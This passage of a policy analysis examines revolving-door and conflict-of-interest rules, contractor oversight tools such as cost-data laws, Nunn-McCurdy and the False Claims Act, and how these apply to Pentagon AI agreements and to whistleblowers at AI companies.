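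The laws also changed who ran for office. The number of new candidates fell by about 15 percent, and the share of candidates who faced no opponent rose by 9.4 percentage points, from 31 percent. Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay out. Fisman and colleagues explain that people with strong ideological motives will run regardless of their job prospects after office, while others take those prospects into account. The evidence on whether the laws deterred the more able candidates was mixed.

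These costs matter less for procurement officers and AI testers, because they do not run for election and a civil service vacancy does not leave an incumbent unopposed. But here too, a ban is most likely to deter people with good outside offers, who are often the people the government needs.

It is harder to establish whether these laws improve government decisions. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) studied state commissions that regulate electricity prices, using data from 1960 to 1996. If the laws made regulators tougher on power companies, prices should have fallen. Industrial prices fell relative to other states, but the effect faded after three or four years, and household and commercial prices did not change. Commissioners under these laws were less likely to take private jobs afterward. They also served shorter terms, so the commissions may have lost experience.

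Electricity regulation may be a poor guide to weapons procurement or AI. Power companies earn thin margins, and regulators must eventually let them recover their costs, so a lenient commissioner can give them little. A contracting officer can give a company much more by approving a price increase on a fixed-price contract.

Municipal bonds, which local governments hire banks to sell, are a closer match to Pentagon purchases of AI. Officials who issue these bonds are also buying a complex product from sellers who know more about it. Fisman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang, which found that bonds became simpler in states that restricted the jobs these officials could take after leaving government. This suggests that the banks had less influence over them.

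Investors also seem to think that restrictions matter. Law and Long describe a 2001 study by Gely and Zardkoohi of companies with ties to cabinet members. Shares in these companies did unusually well when Presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush appointed the members. They did worse under President Clinton, who had introduced tougher limits on later lobbying. The administrations also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

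### Selling, stepping aside and waivers

Officials whose investments conflict with their work can sell them, step aside from the affected decisions, or get a waiver. Selling is the most reliable remedy because nobody has to monitor it afterward. Officials who sell can postpone the tax on their gains, as Emil Michael arranged to do. That helps people from AI companies, whose shares may be hard to sell. In August 2025, the U.S. Office of Government Ethics explained how officials can get this tax treatment for private sales and installment sales.

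The ethics office has long let officials keep publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000, even when they make decisions about the company. The SpaceX shares that Army under secretary Michael Obadal bought in 2026 appear to fall under that limit, but his Anduril stake is far above it.

Recusal, or stepping aside from a matter, works well when a conflict touches a small part of a job. An Army official who owns shares in a drone maker can leave drone contracts to a deputy. Recusal works badly for an official whose whole job is AI policy, because that person would have nothing left to do. It also depends on officials keeping their promise to step aside until they sell their investments. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, alleged that Todd Blanche issued a new Justice Department policy that benefited the cryptocurrency industry before selling his digital assets, although he had promised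 to stay out of such matters. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Waivers let officials keep both the job and the investment. Under section 208, as reproduced by TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, the official must first disclose the interest, and the person who appointed the official must then decide in writing that it is too small to be likely to compromise the official's work. Anyone may ask for a copy of the waiver. Agencies issued 249 of these waivers in 2025, plus 102 under a separate provision for members of advisory committees, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, an analysis for Campaign Legal Center by Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026), reports an average of 120 waivers of the first kind per year from 2021 to 2024.

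The most important AI waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump named White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington gave him a waiver for decisions affecting the digital asset industry as a whole, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI Crypto Czar*. A second waiver in June covered his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. He kept hundreds of technology investments, according to The Public’s Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*.

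The White House could argue that Sacks had already given up a great deal, and that most people who understand AI investment own some of it. Section 208 allows this kind of judgment. But the official who made it worked for the same president as Sacks, and that president had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver. Senators complained, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside could check the facts behind the waiver.

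A waiver also doesn't address benefits that arise without any official decision. When the AI startup Vultron announced $22 million in funding, it advertised that its investor Craft Ventures had been "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". These reports don't show that Sacks did Vultron a favor, but an investment firm can profit from a partner's government title even if the partner does no favors.

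Sacks was a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 for temporary experts, with looser ethics rules. The law allows such people to serve if their agency expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked whether Sacks had passed the limit. He left the post in March 2026, saying that he had reached it, according to AI Directory's *David Sacks leaves White House AI crypto role after SGE limit*. Because only days worked count, the arrangement lasted more than a year. The government has also long interpreted the law to let a person who unexpectedly works more than 130 days keep the status for that year. The category suits a scientist who reviews grant applications a few days a month, but it is a poor fit for someone who shapes national policy on an industry in which he invests.

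### How often anyone enforces the rules

Prosecutors rarely use these laws. In fiscal 2003 the Justice Department prosecuted nearly 23,000 white-collar and official corruption cases. POGO found that 12 of them involved the revolving door and two of those led to convictions. By August 2026, TRAC had recorded two prosecutions under section 208 for fiscal 2026. By comparison, TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions for March 2026* counted 44 defendants charged in federal district courts that month with official corruption of all kinds, most often bribery.

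A low number of prosecutions could mean that most people obey the rules. Senior officials filed 3,568 notices of job negotiations in 2025, so many evidently know the rules, and 99 percent of those who had to disclose their finances publicly did so. But prosecutors also decline most cases. Agencies referred 141 possible violations of the conflict of interest laws in 2025, according to the Office of Government Ethics, and Dylus-Yukins and Payne report that the Justice Department declined 94 percent. They see this as a sign of waning interest in enforcement, but they don't give the rate for earlier years. The Treasury also made 81 of the referrals, so one department's habits may have driven the total.

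Agencies had 274 fewer ethics officials than the year before, and the number in the White House fell from 18 to 4. Most people follow the rules on job moves and financial interests because an ethics official tells them what the rules require, so having fewer advisers may do more damage than having fewer prosecutions.

Agencies punish misconduct far more often on their own. In 2025 they took 1,098 disciplinary actions for breaches of the general conduct rules, but only 18 for breaches of the criminal and civil ethics laws. An agency can suspend or dismiss an employee without proving a crime, but it can't do this once the employee has left, which is when the limits on job moves start to apply.

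Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers and senior civil servants on new jobs, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. In June 2023, former prime minister Boris Johnson told the committee about his new newspaper column half an hour before the paper announced it. The committee called this a clear breach of the rules, but he kept the column.

The government closed the committee in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over civil servants' cases, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over ministers' cases. The government can now ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay. For a cabinet minister that is about £17,000, which a technology company could easily cover. The new system at least has a penalty, but it is too small to deter anyone with a lucrative offer,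 and it is too early to tell whether publicity will deter them.

### Rules for people who buy or test AI

The evidence most strongly favors basing limits on job moves on conditions that people cannot adjust. A rule covering everyone who helped choose a supplier is much harder to avoid than one based on salary. The Procurement Integrity Act sets such a rule for some government buyers, but current law places few limits on people who test products. An engineer at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who evaluates a company's model awards no contracts and may earn less than the salary cutoff in section 207. The engineer could probably join the company the following week, as long as someone else there dealt with the center about the models the engineer had tested.

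For buyers, the evidence also supports a waiting period longer than one year. Emery and Faccio found gains only from officials hired within two years of leaving, though their data don't show exactly when the advantage runs out. Two years is a reasonable minimum, and the ban would have to cover behind-the-scenes advice, because a company can use a former official's knowledge of an agency even if the official never contacts the agency.

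The case for requiring officials to sell shares is based more on reasoning than on data, but it is strong for AI. The field has only a few leading developers, so a decision about one affects the value of the others, as with Emil Michael's xAI stake during the dispute with Anthropic. Selling only shares in companies that hold contracts would therefore not be enough.

Penalties would work better if they also fell on the company, which will still want contracts after the official has retired. A mild example is a 2008 law that forbids defense contractors to pay certain former Pentagon officials in the first two years after they leave unless the officials have asked for written ethics advice.

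| Design feature | An official who buys AI models | An official who tests AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any part in choosing the supplier or setting its terms | Any part in testing the company's models or approving the results |
| Waiting period | Two years without working on sales to the old agency, even behind the scenes | A shorter wait before working on the company's dealings with evaluators |
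| Shares | Sell stakes in all leading AI developers before making decisions | The same, including stock options from an earlier job |
| Waivers | Rare, published with reasons, and approved by someone outside the agency | None for tests of a company in which the official has a stake |
| Penalty for the company | Loss of the contract | A fine, since there may be no contract to cancel |

Testers would need a shorter and narrower ban because they are harder to replace. The study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues found tiny recruitment losses, but these are averages for the whole government. Their model predicts that officials respond more strongly when industry pays more, and AI companies pay very well. A two-year ban on joining any AI company could leave the government with testers whom no AI company wants. Keeping former testers out of their new employer's dealings with evaluators would protect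 the tests while still letting the testers do other research there. The government could also pay them during any wait, which would cost little compared with the contracts and release decisions that depend on their work.

None of these federal limits on job moves apply outside government, so they do not cover the staff of METR or of the auditors that AI companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026. An auditor could criticize a company's safeguards in the spring and join its safety team in the summer, unless the audit contract forbids it.

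## Do audits, competition and whistleblowers restrain contractors?

Limits on job moves and share ownership apply to individuals, so a company can obey all of them and still overcharge the government, hide its costs or sell faulty equipment. To prevent that, the United States has used congressional investigations, cost audits, reports on runaway programs, whistleblower lawsuits and competition between sellers.

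### The Truman Committee

As war approached, Congress hurriedly approved more than $10.5 billion for defense. Senator Harry Truman of Missouri drove 10,000 miles to see how contractors were spending it, according to the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*. He saw building materials being ruined in the snow while hundreds of men collected pay for standing around. On March 1, 1941, the Senate gave him a committee of seven members and $15,000 to investigate.

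Truman asked radio listeners for facts about waste and cheating, and thousands wrote in. One letter alleged that an engine maker owned by Curtiss-Wright was falsifying inspection records. Employees then described how managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork on bad parts, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. The committee found that defective engines had led to the deaths of student pilots, and the War Department sued the company. Some Army officials called such letters "insubordination", which may explain why the Army's own inspectors had not exposed the problem.

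The Levin Center repeats a common belief that the Truman Committee saved $10 to $15 billion while spending less than $1 million. HistoryNet attributes the higher figure to Truman. Savings of $15 billion would be 5 percent of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war, which is possible, but neither source shows how the figure was calculated. The estimate of $250 million saved on camp construction is easier to follow. The committee found that building camps routinely cost far more than planned, and the money was saved by adopting its recommendation that the Army Corps of Engineers manage the work.

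The Truman Committee could embarrass people but not punish them. It also avoided some awkward subjects, including the NAACP's complaint that military contractors discriminated in hiring. Its members approved all 51 reports unanimously, which made it hard for either party to dismiss them. The Senate made the committee a permanent subcommittee in 1948, and it still exists. By 1953 Joseph McCarthy chaired it and used it to hunt for communists, so the quality of its oversight depends heavily on who leads it.

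### Making sellers show their costs

The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 is meant to prevent overcharging before the government signs a contract. A company negotiating a large contract without competition must hand over its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If bad data raised the price, the government can recover the difference. GAO's *Contract Pricing* reported that Pentagon auditors found $3.67 billion in overpricing of this kind in fiscal 1987 through 1991. GAO's *Status of Defective Pricing* reported that the Pentagon had historically recovered about half of what its auditors recommended.

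The best evidence that the law works comes from contracts near its size threshold. Officials may judge for themselves that a price is reasonable on contracts below the threshold, but on larger ones they must get cost data or expect several bids. *Show Your Hand* (Nathan 2024) compares contracts just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. Those above it attracted more bids and had fewer renegotiations and cost overruns. The comparison provides little evidence about contracts for fighter jets, which are far larger than any threshold Congress is likely to set.

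The known way around the law is to sell in small orders. TransDigm makes aircraft spare parts, and all but two of its contracts in one Pentagon audit fell below the law's threshold, then $750,000. Officials could still ask for cost data, but The Intercept (2019) reported that the company refused in 15 of 16 cases. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found a reasonable profit on only one contract in the sample, which was also the only one for which officials had used cost data. TransDigm refunded $16.1 million after a House hearing. A later Inspector General audit found at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 105 of the company's parts.

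Congress has since loosened the law. The threshold rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that officials can also now skip cost data when they find "adequate price competition", even without two viable bids.

Supporters of the changes argue that certified cost data are expensive to prepare and keep new companies out of defense work. That is a reasonable concern for small orders. But Nathan's results suggest that the law helps partly by pushing officials to find more bidders, so the second change may cost more than expected.

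### Reporting runaway programs

A rule written in 1982 by Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when the cost per unit of one of its largest weapons programs rises 15 percent above the current baseline estimate or 30 percent above the original one. If the cost rises 25 percent above the current estimate or 50 percent above the original, the program must end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do.

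Defense secretaries usually sign the certification that lets a program continue. The F-35 crossed the higher limit for cost growth in 2010, and the Sentinel nuclear missile crossed it in 2024, when its estimated cost had grown 81 percent to about $141 billion. Both programs continued. By 2011, GAO had counted 74 breaches by 47 programs since 1997.

For years the Pentagon could also reset its estimate and start counting again. Congress closed that gap in the mid-2000s by requiring a comparison with the original estimate. But the rule does not cover the faster "middle tier" route for buying weapons.

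The rule can also raise false alarms. Suppose a program spends $10 billion on development and plans to buy 100 aircraft at $100 million each, for a total of $200 million per aircraft. If Congress cuts the order to 50, the development cost is spread over fewer aircraft and the total rises to $300 million each, a 50 percent increase without any overspending.

The Pentagon's regular cost reports to Congress at least give outsiders data. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) used the reports on 194 major programs from 1986 to 2001. Adjusted for the number of weapons bought, costs grew by about 2.5 percent a year on average, and in 14 percent of cases they grew by more than 10 percent in a single year. The rule did not stop cost growth, though growth might have been worse without it.

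### Paying whistleblowers

Under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, a company that knowingly bills the government falsely owes three times the loss, plus penalties. Anyone with evidence can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Congress weakened the incentives in 1943, and such suits became rare. It strengthened them in 1986, and successful whistleblowers now typically receive 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed 31 suits in fiscal 1987 and a record 1,297 in fiscal 2025.

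The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* give the results for defense cases from October 1986 to September 2025.

| Defense cases | Amount |
|---|---|
| All settlements and judgments | $7.74 billion |
| From whistleblower suits that the government joined or pursued | $4.44 billion |
| From whistleblower suits that the government declined | $0.39 billion |
| Paid to whistleblowers | $0.83 billion |

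Whistleblowers brought in 62 percent of the money and received about 17 percent of what their suits recovered. The suits the government declined to join recovered little, so its support matters a great deal.

Defense recoveries under the False Claims Act reached $634 million in fiscal 2025, more than six times the previous year's total. But they have averaged about $200 million a year since 1986, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $300 billion or more that the Pentagon now spends on contracts annually. The recoveries alone cannot show whether fraud is uncommon, the law deters it, or most of it escapes notice. Only 41 of the 1,297 new whistleblower suits in 2025 concerned the military, and most of the money recovered under the law came from health care.

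The law punishes false claims but doesn't limit prices. A company that bids low and then negotiates a lawful increase, as politically connected companies tend to do, has made no false claim. The whistleblower suits also face a legal threat. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting private people sue on the government's behalf is unconstitutional, and the Justice Department appealed.

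### Competition between sellers

Competition should restrain prices without any investigator. Carril and Duggan used the defense mergers of the 1990s to measure what happens when competition weakens, studying 97 markets, such as guided missiles, from 1985 to 2001. They measured each market's concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. If two companies with 10 percent each merge, the total rises by 0.20² − (0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.02.

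The mergers affected some markets much more than others. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Lockheed had about 22 percent of the guided missile market and Martin Marietta had 5 percent, so the merger noticeably increased concentration there. In the weapons category, Martin Marietta had 21 percent and Lockheed almost nothing, so concentration changed little. Comparing such markets separates the effect of the mergers from industry-wide changes.

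Carril and Duggan found that an increase of 0.02 raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The share awarded through contracts that pay the seller's costs plus a fee rose by 5.1 points, from an average of 15 percent. As a check, they looked at the markets that the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected. Regulators blocked that merger, and those markets showed no such changes.

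Yet costs did not clearly rise. Major programs run by merged companies became 1 to 2 percent more expensive than other programs, a difference that could easily be chance. Carril and Duggan conclude that the government's power as the main buyer kept prices down. That is plausible, but their figures are consistent with anything from a 9 percent fall in costs to a 13 percent rise. Carril and Duggan also do not measure whether fewer suppliers meant worse weapons or less innovation.

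Attracting more bidders can also lead to worse performance. The Pentagon has to advertise contracts expected to exceed $25,000, and Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied awards on both sides of that threshold. Advertising increased the number of bids by about 60 percent and cut prices by 6 percent, but it made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely, mainly in services and complex purchases. The new bidders tended to perform worse than the companies officials would otherwise have invited. Competition works best when the buyer can describe exactly what it wants, which is hard with a new AI tool.

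### Why some checks last

The checks differ in who can use them and in what happens when they find something.

| Check | Who can start it | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman Committee | Senators, often after a letter | Hearings and reports | None of its own |
| Cost data | A contracting officer, above the threshold | Almost nothing | A lower price if auditors find false data |
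| Nunn-McCurdy rule | Nobody has to, because cost growth triggers it | Notices to Congress | Cancellation, unless the Secretary certifies the program |
| False Claims Act | Anyone with evidence | The case, once a court unseals it | Triple damages |
| Competition | The buyer | Usually the winner and the price | A lost sale |

The False Claims Act has probably lasted because people outside the government can start a case and earn a reward. These suits became rare when Congress made them less attractive and returned when it restored the reward.

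Cost-data rules are much easier to weaken. Contractors notice every change in the threshold at which the rules apply, while taxpayers cannot see the overcharges that the missing data would have revealed. Publicity alone does little to protect oversight either. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office was legally required to report its findings, yet a defense secretary cut its staff by half with one order. The Nunn-McCurdy rule has an automatic penalty, but the official who can waive it usually wants the weapon.

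### What the AI agreements leave out

Many of these rules apply only to ordinary procurement contracts. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with OpenAI was an other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own deal as one too. Google's and xAI's agreements had the same ceiling and much of the same wording, so they were very probably the same type.

Congress allowed this form of agreement partly to attract companies unwilling to follow the government's accounting rules. It is exempt from the federal purchasing regulation, the cost-data law and the cost accounting standards, and losing bidders generally cannot ask GAO to review the award. Officials must still seek competition where practicable, GAO can usually examine the records of agreements worth more than $5 million, and the False Claims Act covers any false demand for federal money.

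A prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger purchase without a new competition, if officials held one for the prototype and the company completed the work. The Army began developing a combat headset with Microsoft under a prototype agreement in 2018, and the deal grew to as much as $22 billion. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the deal did not produce an effective prototype and that the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril.

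Losing the cost-data rule matters less for AI than for spare parts because AI models have commercial prices. Those prices are less useful, though, for judging what a special version on a classified network should cost. Using ordinary contracts would not necessarily restore the rule. The fiscal 2026 defense act calls for exempting "nontraditional" contractors from it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. This category generally covers companies that have not recently worked under the full cost accounting standards. AI companies probably qualify, although JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* warns that this depends on the facts and the contract.

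The False Claims Act applies to AI companies only when federal money is involved. A company that billed the Pentagon for safety tests it never ran could owe triple damages. But if it published a misleading safety report, or broke a promise under the White House accord, a whistleblower might have no bill to challenge.

### What a records lawsuit can reveal

Secrecy makes all these checks harder to use. Toh and Ayoub report that the military's lists of its AI systems are secret and that some intelligence agencies classify their AI spending. They also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about privately owned systems to test them properly.

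The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The Intercept used it to obtain the AI agreements, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents showed what each company had promised and how the terms changed, including the advisory work and OpenAI's engineers inside the military. But The Intercept published them about 14 months after the first signatures, long after the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over a follow-up agreement.

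The law lets agencies withhold military secrets and confidential business information, and the government cited both when it redacted the later additions. The law also does not cover records that only a company holds, such as internal safety tests.

A contract also cannot show how soldiers used a model. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If the chief executive does not know, the company's engineers probably cannot report such use.

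### Protection for AI whistleblowers

Employees can report what their companies know, but doing so is risky. The False Claims Act forbids employers to punish people for trying to stop fraud against the government. Another federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report gross waste, lawbreaking or dangers to public safety to Congress, inspectors general or their own managers. Congress wrote that law for contracts and grants, so it may not protect people working under other transaction agreements. Both laws offer little protection to an engineer worried about a model that the government has not bought.

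California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier AI companies who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

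The law excludes many employees, including engineers who discover a danger outside their own job. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, which was at the center of the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals.

Senator Charles Grassley, who also led the 1986 changes to the False Claims Act, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover reports of AI security flaws and violations nationwide, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

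SB 53 and Grassley's bill would protect or compensate people who suffer retaliation, but neither offers whistleblowers a share of any money recovered, the reward that revived fraud suits after 1986. Safety failures often lead to no recovery at all. An AI engineer who reports a danger may be risking stock worth millions of dollars, and the best likely outcome is getting the job back.
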